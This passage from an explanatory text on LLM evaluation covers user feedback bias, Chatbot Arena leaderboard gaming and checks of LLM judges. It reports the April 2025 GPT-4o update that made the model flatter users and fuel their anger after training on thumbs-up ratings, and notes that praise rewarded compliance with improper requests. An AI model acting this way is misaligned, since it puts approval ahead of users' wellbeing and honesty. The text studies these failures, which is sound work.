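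Other data fit this account. In Farrow and colleagues' review of inserted errors, two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, and agreement rose to 84% when four kinds of error were excluded. The reviewers judged whether each error would change diagnosis or treatment, a question that suits a wrong dose but not errors such as an invented study cited to support correct advice. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, eight physicians labelled whether a clinical choice promotes a value, violates it or is neutral. They agreed only 59% of the time, but in 83% of the disagreements one of the labels was "neutral". They mostly disagreed about whether a value was at stake and seldom about whether the choice promoted or violated it, which a majority vote would not have shown.

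Response sets also have drawbacks. A rater can tick both boxes to avoid a hard decision, and a judge can match the raters more easily when they allow more options. A company also still has to decide whether its chatbot may give the answer. Whether to adjudicate depends on why the experts differ. If they disagree about the maximum dose of a drug, one of them is wrong and someone should look it up. But when they have incomplete information and disagree about how urgently to send a patient to hospital, the split may be the most accurate label available. In both cases, evaluators should keep each rater's original label. They can compute a majority vote from those labels later, but the winning label alone won't show whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

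## Collecting user feedback and allowing for its biases

Experts can check whether an answer is right, but they usually have to guess what the user wanted it for. Users know this, and a popular product has far more of them than an evaluator could hire as raters. But most users never give feedback, and those who do are unrepresentative and react to whatever they happen to notice. Before tying an automated score to these reactions, an evaluator has to work out which users responded and what they were reacting to.

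### Clicks, votes, complaints and behaviour

The simplest way to collect feedback is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The product stores each click with the conversation and the model version that wrote the answer. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report that users rate 0.5% to 5% of interactions in deployed products. A click doesn't include a reason, so a thumbs-down could be about a wrong fact, a slow reply or a refusal.

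In a side-by-side vote, the product shows a user two answers to the same request and asks which is better. How generously each user rates matters less here, because a user who likes everything still has to pick one. But votes only rank models against each other, so a model that wins most of its votes against bad competitors can still be bad.

Users also give feedback in their next message. After the chatbot answers, the woman whose calf has ached since her flight might rephrase her question, say that the answer is wrong, correct it ("I said my calf, not my knee"), ask for something it left out, or thank the chatbot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used these five categories to label users' messages in just over 100 conversations. The user's second message contained feedback, most of it negative, in 43 of 74 conversations from a public site for comparing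 models and in 30 of 34 from WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so evaluators use an LLM to find the feedback. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models probably do better, but it is worth labelling a few hundred messages by hand to check. People also sometimes disagree about whether a message contains feedback, and two of the researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.70.

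Usage patterns include copying an answer, downloading a file, trying again and coming back the next day. They cover all users, including those who never click a feedback button, but they can be ambiguous. For example, a long conversation may mean that the user is absorbed or stuck.

Companies can compare any of these signals in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so if one group clicks thumbs up more often than chance would explain, the difference between the versions caused it.

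### Who clicks

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, each with a different user, and satisfies 80% of the users. Of the 800 satisfied users, 1% (8 users) click thumbs up. Of the 200 dissatisfied users, 5% (10 users) click thumbs down. The company sees 8 approvals in 18 clicks and concludes that 44% of its users are satisfied.

With so few clicks, the 44% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A million conversations would give the company 18,000 clicks and a very small margin of error, but the bias would remain.

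If the company knew that dissatisfied users were five times as likely to click, it could undo the bias. There are 0.8 thumbs up for every thumbs down, and 0.8 × 5 = 4 satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, which is 80%. But the company doesn't know the five. It knows only that there were 1,000 conversations, 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, and very different products could produce those counts:

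| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 8 | 10 |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 8 | 10 |

The number of thumbs up equals conversations × share satisfied × click rate of the satisfied, and the number of thumbs down equals conversations × share dissatisfied × click rate of the dissatisfied. These two equations have three unknowns (the share satisfied and the two click rates), so no statistical method can determine the share satisfied from the clicks alone.

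An A/B test partly solves this problem. If a new version satisfies 85% of users and people's clicking habits stay the same, the company can expect 8.5 thumbs up and 7.5 thumbs down per thousand conversations. Approval rises from 44% to 53%, which is the right direction but exaggerates the improvement. But a new version can also change people's clicking habits. Suppose it still satisfies 80% of users, but is so warm that 2% of satisfied users click instead of 1%. The company then gets 16 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, and approval rises to 62% even though the share of satisfied users hasn't changed.

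### Reweighting the clicks

Survey researchers often adjust for unrepresentative samples with *post-stratification*. They divide the population into groups, estimate the result within each group, and average the estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

Suppose that 7,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 conversations are about writing and 3,000 are about coding. Users are satisfied with 90% of the writing conversations and 50% of the coding conversations, or 78% overall. They click thumbs up or thumbs down in 1% of writing conversations and 5% of coding conversations, and within each topic satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. The writing conversations then get 63 thumbs up in 70 clicks, and the coding conversations get 75 in 150. Pooling all the clicks gives 138 out of 220, or 63%. Weighting each topic's rate by its share of conversations gives the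 correct figure, 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

The method fails if dissatisfied users click more often than satisfied ones within a topic, which is likely. Every topic's approval rate is then too low, and so is any average of them. If the first chatbot satisfied 80% of users in every topic, and users had the same clicking habits, each topic would have a measured approval rate of 44%.

Morandi and Viswanathan add software that groups the conversations by meaning, so nobody has to define the topics, and a hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates all the topics together. When a topic has few clicks, the model pulls its estimate towards the average of the others, so three thumbs down on a rare topic don't count as 0% satisfaction. To solve the problem of the three unknowns, they also give the model the prior assumptions that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users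 about 2.5 times as often, both with wide margins. They make no strong assumption about how many users are satisfied.

Their feedback was simulated. They took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as "satisfied" (62.5% of answers), and had a program generate the clicks. The clustering software could not place about half of the answers in any topic, so they dropped those. They then varied how much more often dissatisfied users could click. These are the errors in the estimated share of satisfied users, in percentage points:

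| Maximum click ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | Raw approval rate | Weighting by topic | Adding assumptions about clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The assumptions helped a lot when the bias was large and did harm when there was none. They were also close to the truth, since the simulated satisfied users clicked 7% of the time on average, but at a maximum ratio of 10 the model could only narrow satisfaction to between 38% and 72%. That range contained the true value, as did the ranges in all 50 repeat runs. The simulated users gave feedback in 17% of conversations at this setting, far more than real users do.

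Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company assume about half of its users are satisfied, which makes the click ratio equal to the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up. For 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, the click ratio is 1.25, and correcting with it gives 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 satisfied user per dissatisfied one, or 50%. But any other pair of counts would also give 50%, because the calculation just returns the share that was assumed. They reply that the wide margins allow for a wrong guess, but this makes the answer vaguer without adding information.

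It is safer to try a range of click ratios. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. If the click ratio lies in that range, the chatbot with 8 thumbs up and 10 down satisfies between 55% and 83% of its users. To narrow this down, the company needs human labels for a random sample of conversations, including those in which nobody clicked. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend such a sample as a check.

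### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The feedback in that simulation was always honest, so a satisfied user never clicked thumbs down. In practice, users can also approve of answers that are bad for them, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI gave its account of this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI was updating the model behind ChatGPT. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings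 probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new model. The company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, were less sure. Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

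OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering people, fuelling their anger and reinforcing other negative emotions. Late that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

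The offline evaluations could only find problems that somebody had written a test for. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but the company's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused on malicious users rather than ordinary ones.

The A/B test could show that users liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good for them. If the model praised someone's rash plan and that person clicked thumbs up, the click counted as a success. OpenAI had also trained the model to earn thumbs up and then used thumbs up to help decide whether the training had worked. Thumbs up would be expected to increase even if the model had only learned to please people.

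The testers could notice a quality nobody had defined because they had long conversations with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. But they couldn't say how often the problem occurred or how serious it was, which made their doubts hard to weigh against a percentage. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) blames this partly on engineers' inclination to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answer. In ordinary products, the user who gives a thumbs rating or side-by-side vote nearly always wrote the prompt too.

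OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give its testers' judgement more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Giving testers' judgement more weight would have helped in this case. But OpenAI didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to say how much weight their unease deserves in general.

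### What complaints are worth

A written complaint at least gives a reason, which a thumbs-down does not. Researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from it.

Liu and colleagues used complaints to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They collected conversations in which a user had complained, and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer to the original request, either with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained the small models on the new answers. With the WildChat conversations, Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, when trained on answers written with the complaint than on those written without it (6.86 against 6.38), but lower on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests (23.4 against 28.0). Mistral showed the same pattern, with a larger drop on WildBench, from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests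 already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

In both sets of conversations, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. Training a model to earn praise would therefore encourage it to comply with such requests.

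Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful and that the automated scoring hides this. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had an LLM plant a fault in each, in four different ways. In one of their examples, a database command that deletes inactive accounts became a command that deletes every account. Another model then tried to improve the faulty answer, with or without a complaint that explained how to fix it. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. These are the shares of answers in which the model fixed the problem:

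| Model | Planted faults, no complaint | Planted faults, with complaint | Real cases, no complaint | Real cases, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 26% | 53% |

They then selected the cases in which only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem. They gave an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original request and both answers, and had it pick the better answer or call a tie. In the real cases, the judge picked the corrected answer only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash (215 cases) and 54% for Qwen3-8B (274 cases). The other 66% for Gemini 3 Flash may include ties as well as cases where the judge picked the uncorrected answer.

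Their method for deciding which answers were corrected is the weak point. They used another LLM-based check, which read the complaint and judged whether the new answer had dealt with it. The check's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on the planted faults but 0.24 on the real cases. If the check was often wrong, many of the 215 and 274 cases don't belong in the comparison, and the judge may have been right not to prefer the supposedly corrected answer. The check may be better than the 0.24 suggests, because that figure comes from only 63 cases and kappa can be low when one label is much more common than the other. But as things stand, the 34% and 54% show only that two automated methods disagree about real complaints, not that the judge is at fault.

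The planted faults are better evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. On these, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 55% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. So a strong judge missed real errors, and it missed more of them when a model nearly as strong had failed to find the error without help. However, these complaints were unusually good, since the model that planted the fault also wrote the complaint. Complaints indicating only that something was wrong, which give about as much information as a thumbs-down, raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 3 points, compared with 9 for the full complaints.

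The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues also compared answers directly using a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. On the conversations from the comparison site, answers written with the complaint beat answers written without it 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't. This fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation that a complaint often contains new information about what the user wants, and a judge without that information may mark down an answer for using it. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that the drop on WildBench was a mistake by the judge. The training may have made the models worse at following detailed instructions.

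An evaluator can avoid much of this argument by using complaints to find possible faults and having a person check them. The complaints need sorting first. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out those that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and only 48% passed. In their example of a complaint that fails, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. It would be unfair to count the first recipe as an error.

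### Public votes and how to win them

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and now called Arena, produces the best-known ranking of AI models from side-by-side votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each AI model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

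Voters reward style as well as substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, who helped to run the site, measured this by adding terms to the model:

chance that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B + γ × style difference)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ is the weight that voters give to a style feature. For length, the style difference is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their total length, so 20 words against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. The researchers also included headings, bold text and lists, but length mattered most by far. When they adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, found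 that a positive tone also wins votes, though its weight was small (0.03 for a very positive tone, against 0.24 for length).

An answer may be longer because it explains more, in which case adjusting for length also removes some of the effect of quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to separate the two effects.

Developers can also exploit the voting. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on the site, but visitors had voted on a different version from the one Meta released. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version they voted on was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

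Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many variants, see their scores and publish only the best. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so identical models should differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. With 27 identical variants and the same margin, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.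 Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Arena's operators objected to much of this. They pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen the size of that difference. By their analysis, a developer who tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this gain disappears as new people vote on the released model. They also said that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

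New votes remove the luck, but some variants really are more popular with the site's voters, and that advantage remains however many people vote. The reply presents this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. That is true if the voters want what other users want. If they like long, cheerful answers more than other users do, a developer who picks the winner from 27 variants is partly selecting for length and cheerfulness.

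The two sides also disagreed about how much the site's data helps a model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's voting data, which they could use for training. In their experiment, a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when they increased the site's share of its training data from 0% to 70%. The operators pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an LLM, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

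### Arena in late 2026

Some of the criticism led to changes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also gives less weight to matchups that occur unusually often. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include a public list of retired models. A developer that offers a model on the site before its official release must confirm in writing that the site version and the released version are identical. But developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and set a public limit on the number of variants, perhaps three at a time, and it has done neither.

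Careless and dishonest voters are another risk. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that such a ranking can become unreliable when only 10% of votes are of poor quality. Arena now discards votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. It also drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name, and limits how often the same prompt can count. Tightening the prompt limit removed about 10% of votes.

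New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into votes between two models. The requests in these votes were longer and harder than before, but voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, as it does for style. Since July 2026 it has also had a leaderboard that it describes as taking into account factual accuracy as well as preference.

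Arena no longer relies on votes alone to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It combines several signals from each session, including approve and disapprove buttons and whether the user praises the agent more often than they complain. Another signal, steerability, is about how well an agent responds to corrections. Until September 2026 it measured only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made many mistakes had many chances to score, and one that got everything right the first time earned nothing. Arena now counts every turn it can judge, including those where the user had nothing to correct.

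## Checking an automated judge against human labels

A team with human labels can measure how closely an LLM judge agrees with them. It tunes the judge on some of the labelled items, compares the judge's labels with the human labels on the rest, and then tests the judge for known faults, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

### Setting labels aside

Suppose physicians have labelled 200 of the medical chatbot's answers safe or unsafe. The team picks 80 at random for tuning the judge and sets aside the other 120. It can use the 80 however it likes, for example to rewrite the judge's prompt or try other models. When it has finished tuning, it runs the judge on the 120 and reports the agreement with the physicians' labels.

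The split matters because editing a prompt until the disagreements disappear fits it to those particular answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal adjustments of this kind as cheating. If the team changes the prompt again after a disappointing result on the 120, those become tuning data and the team needs new labels. Perfect agreement on a small set also proves little, because a judge that is wrong about 5% of answers would match all the labels in a set of 30 more than a fifth of the time.

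A good record on a public benchmark can't replace this check. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgements. It reports that judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, though its own table shows Llama 3.3 70B moving 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench's labels are experts' preferences, while JudgeBench's are about objective correctness, and a judge can be good at predicting one and bad at the other. Part of the movement is probably noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.38 and 0.51, so tiny differences decided the order there. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning, so they might do better with it on.

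### What each agreement measure hides

Raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance, so Norman and colleagues want kappa, which corrects for chance, to be the headline figure. On MT-Bench, judges with about 85% raw agreement had kappas of about 0.48. The researchers attribute this gap to chance, which can't fully explain it. With three equally common labels (A wins, B wins, tie), chance agreement would be one-third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them. Checking that two agreement figures cover the same items is worthwhile before comparing them.

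Rank correlation measures whether the judge and the physician raters put answers in the same order. If the judge scores every answer exactly one point higher than they do, the correlation is 1, but the average is a point too high and too many answers pass. Kappa would reveal that error, but not whether the judge's mistakes favour one system.

Suppose physicians and two judges each read 100 answers from chatbot A and 100 from chatbot B:

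| | Physicians | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted from A | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| Answers accepted from B | 70 | 78 | 62 |
| Agreement with physicians | – | 92% | 80% |
| Kappa | – | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Judge X favors long answers. It wrongly rejects eight of A's good answers, which are short, and wrongly accepts eight of B's bad ones, which are long. Judge Y is wrong about a fifth of the good answers and a fifth of the bad ones, whichever chatbot wrote them. Judge X agrees with the human labels on far more individual answers than Judge Y does, but it ranks B above A. Judge Y keeps A ahead, although it shrinks A's lead from 10 answers to 6.

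The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the judge will be used. A team that uses it to block unsafe answers one at a time should prefer X. A team that is choosing between the chatbots should look at the judge's errors on each one separately. It could also check whether the judge ranks a set of systems in the same order as people do, but this takes more than a few systems, because a judge that ranked three at random would get the order right one time in six.

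### Order, length and self-preference

To test for position bias, evaluators show the judge each pair of answers twice, in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the answer shown first 50% of the time. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, so Qwen chose one position in about 69% of its comparisons.

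When the researchers repeated the same comparisons, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash had reliabilities of about 0.99. A reliable judge can still have position bias, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable. The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Length bias is harder to test because a longer answer may really be better. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, because people's votes on MT-Bench can be partly predicted from the form of the answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained a simple program on surface features such as length and formatting, and it matched 67.4% of those votes. A judge that agrees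 with people most of the time would probably share some of that pattern. It is safer to check on one's own data whether the judge overrates long answers compared with the human labels.

The same result gives a useful baseline. If a rule such as "prefer the longer answer" matches 67% of the labels, a judge that matches 70% gives little evidence that it can assess anything besides length. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the rule "prefer the shorter answer" was right for 59.7% of pairs, because the benchmark's designers had overcorrected when trying to stop models from winning by length.

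Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. A strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives, so a high score for itself doesn't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting reference judgements of quality from the judge's scores for its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for an equally wrong one from a similarly capable model. Without that comparison, a judge may look biased when it picks its own wrong answer only because it can't solve the problem.

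The evidence on whether hiding the models' names reduces self-preference is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Showing the names made the effect about 8% smaller. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. But they used a task designed to remove differences in writing style, so the judges may have had no familiar style to prefer. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had produced it.

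Hiding model names from the judge takes little effort and is worth doing, but the judge may still score answers in its own style higher. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when judges graded against a rubric, and found it was stronger for answers that the judge recognised as its own. A judge from a different developer is a better choice. If that isn't possible, the team can compare the judge's scores with human labels, separately for the judge's own answers and for other models' answers.

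### Noticing the change that matters

Tests for position and length bias check that a judge's verdict stays the same when it should. A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass all of these tests, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether verdicts change when they should.

The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits to claims. Some edits widened the scope, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made the claim stronger by removing a "may" or adding "substantially". A third group changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Three people who didn't know which version was edited decided whether each edit made the claim go too far. The researchers kept only the edits that worked as intended, so the right answers came from people and not from a model.

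They then set each of seven judges so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most edits that mattered, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout the fewest, at 9%. All seven detected wider scope more often than stronger wording (38% against 26% on average). They detected removed hedges least often, at 21%.

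These were mostly small, cheap models, and a less strict stability requirement would have let them catch more. The test also doesn't measure how well judges notice other kinds of change. It doesn't cover length either, because the human annotators couldn't agree on whether padding changed a claim's meaning. Some of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which is itself a claim.

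Evaluators can build a similar test for their own judge. For the woman with the sore calf, one edit could change "see a doctor today" to "see a doctor this month", and another could turn the paragraph into bullet points. A physician confirms that only the first makes the answer unsafe. If the judge passes both versions, its agreement with physicians on ordinary answers may come mostly from easy cases.

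### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures determines how much agreement is enough, which depends on how well the experts agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore tests whether the judge matches the group of experts at least as well as a member of that group does, instead of setting a fixed threshold.

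The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. Suppose three physicians have labelled 100 answers. To compare the judge with physician A, the evaluator counts how many of the other two physicians agree with A on each answer and how many agree with the judge. Whichever has more agreement wins that answer, and ties count for both. If the judge wins 12 answers, A wins 18 and they tie on 70, the judge is at least as good as A on 82% of answers, and A is at least as good as the judge on 88%.

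A is 6 points ahead, but a physician costs far more than a judge. The test therefore gives the judge an allowance, written ε, and asks whether the judge is behind by significantly less than that:

t = (0.06 − ε) / (standard deviation of the differences / √100) = (0.06 − ε) / 0.055

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge beats A with an allowance of 0.2 (t ≈ −2.6, p = 0.006) but not with 0.1 (t ≈ −0.7). The evaluator repeats the test leaving out B and then C, and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

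The same judge, with the same record, can therefore replace an expert but not a crowdworker. This makes financial sense because replacing an expert saves more money. But people tend to hire experts when mistakes are serious, which makes a generous allowance hard to defend. A hospital, for example, could choose a smaller allowance before seeing the results. Reporting that a judge passed the alternative annotator test means little without also reporting the allowance.

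Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team should therefore run the test separately for each criterion in its rubric.

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes. By default, the test allows the judge to increase human disagreement by up to 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by up to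 0.04.

With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). The count rose to 95 (47%) when a judge could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, but this figure is probably too high because picking the best prompt on the same items is a form of tuning. About 100 items were often enough. Image labels with known right answers made it possible to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

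When people hardly agree, a judge that answers at random can pass, because there is little agreement for it to lower. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. Neither version of the test can detect a mistake that the judge and the people both make. Both versions also average over all items, so Judge X in the table above might pass and still pick the wrong chatbot.

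### High agreement and false findings

Researchers often report a judge's agreement with people and then run significance tests on its scores as if people had given them. When two systems are equally good, such a test should find a difference only 5% of the time. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases and found much higher rates. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes/no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

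A judge whose scores track true quality more closely can be more likely to find a false difference between two chatbots. Suppose the chatbots are equally good, and the quality of their answers varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge scores 500 answers from each and gives chatbot B 0.2 points too much because its answers are longer. If the judge's other errors are small (a standard deviation of 0.3 points), its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, and about 86% of such studies would find a significant difference between the chatbots. If its other errors are large (2 points), the correlation falls to 0.45, and about 29% of studies would find a significant difference.

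The bias is the same in both cases, but large random errors make it harder to detect until more answers are scored. With 2,000 answers from each chatbot, the noisy judge would produce a false finding 81% of the time. A judge whose errors were the same for both chatbots would do so only 5% of the time, however noisy it was. The danger therefore comes from errors that differ between the two chatbots, which an overall agreement figure doesn't measure.

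Such errors can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's simulated examples, new instructions make an AI tool's feedback shorter and 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. The judge is biased toward long answers, so its scores show no difference, even though its agreement with the human labels is 0.83.

Arawjo's main demonstration uses 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then imagines a careful researcher who doesn't have those scores and relies on LLM judges. The researcher averages the scores of six judges from six providers, gives the judges examples from a separate set of essays, and has two people rate 30 random essays per topic. The kappa between judges and people is 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement".

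The researcher then tests the judges' scores on all 860 essays and finds a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Essays about distance learning score 0.17 points lower than essays about positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). Neither difference appears in the human scores. The judges score essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. These errors are small on a five-point scale, but with 860 essays they are enough to produce a statistically significant difference.

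Arawjo repeated the human check with 300 different random selections of essays. The median kappa was 0.63, so the check would usually have reassured the researcher. But the judges' scores were the same each time, so all 300 repeats concern a single false finding. Arawjo also chose these topics because their human scores were close, and most of the judges were small, older models. The case shows that a careful procedure can fail, but not how often. Arawjo concludes that researchers should always correct the judge's scores with the human labels, even when agreement looks high, using a method such as prediction-powered inference.

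### Building a metric from 80 labels

Human labels can also help to create a metric. This is useful when a team has some thumbs up and thumbs down but doesn't know what the users were reacting to. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, automate the process:

1. An LLM reads the task description and some of the feedback, and proposes criteria. By default the system turns these into 17 judges, some with a single criterion and some with a full rubric.
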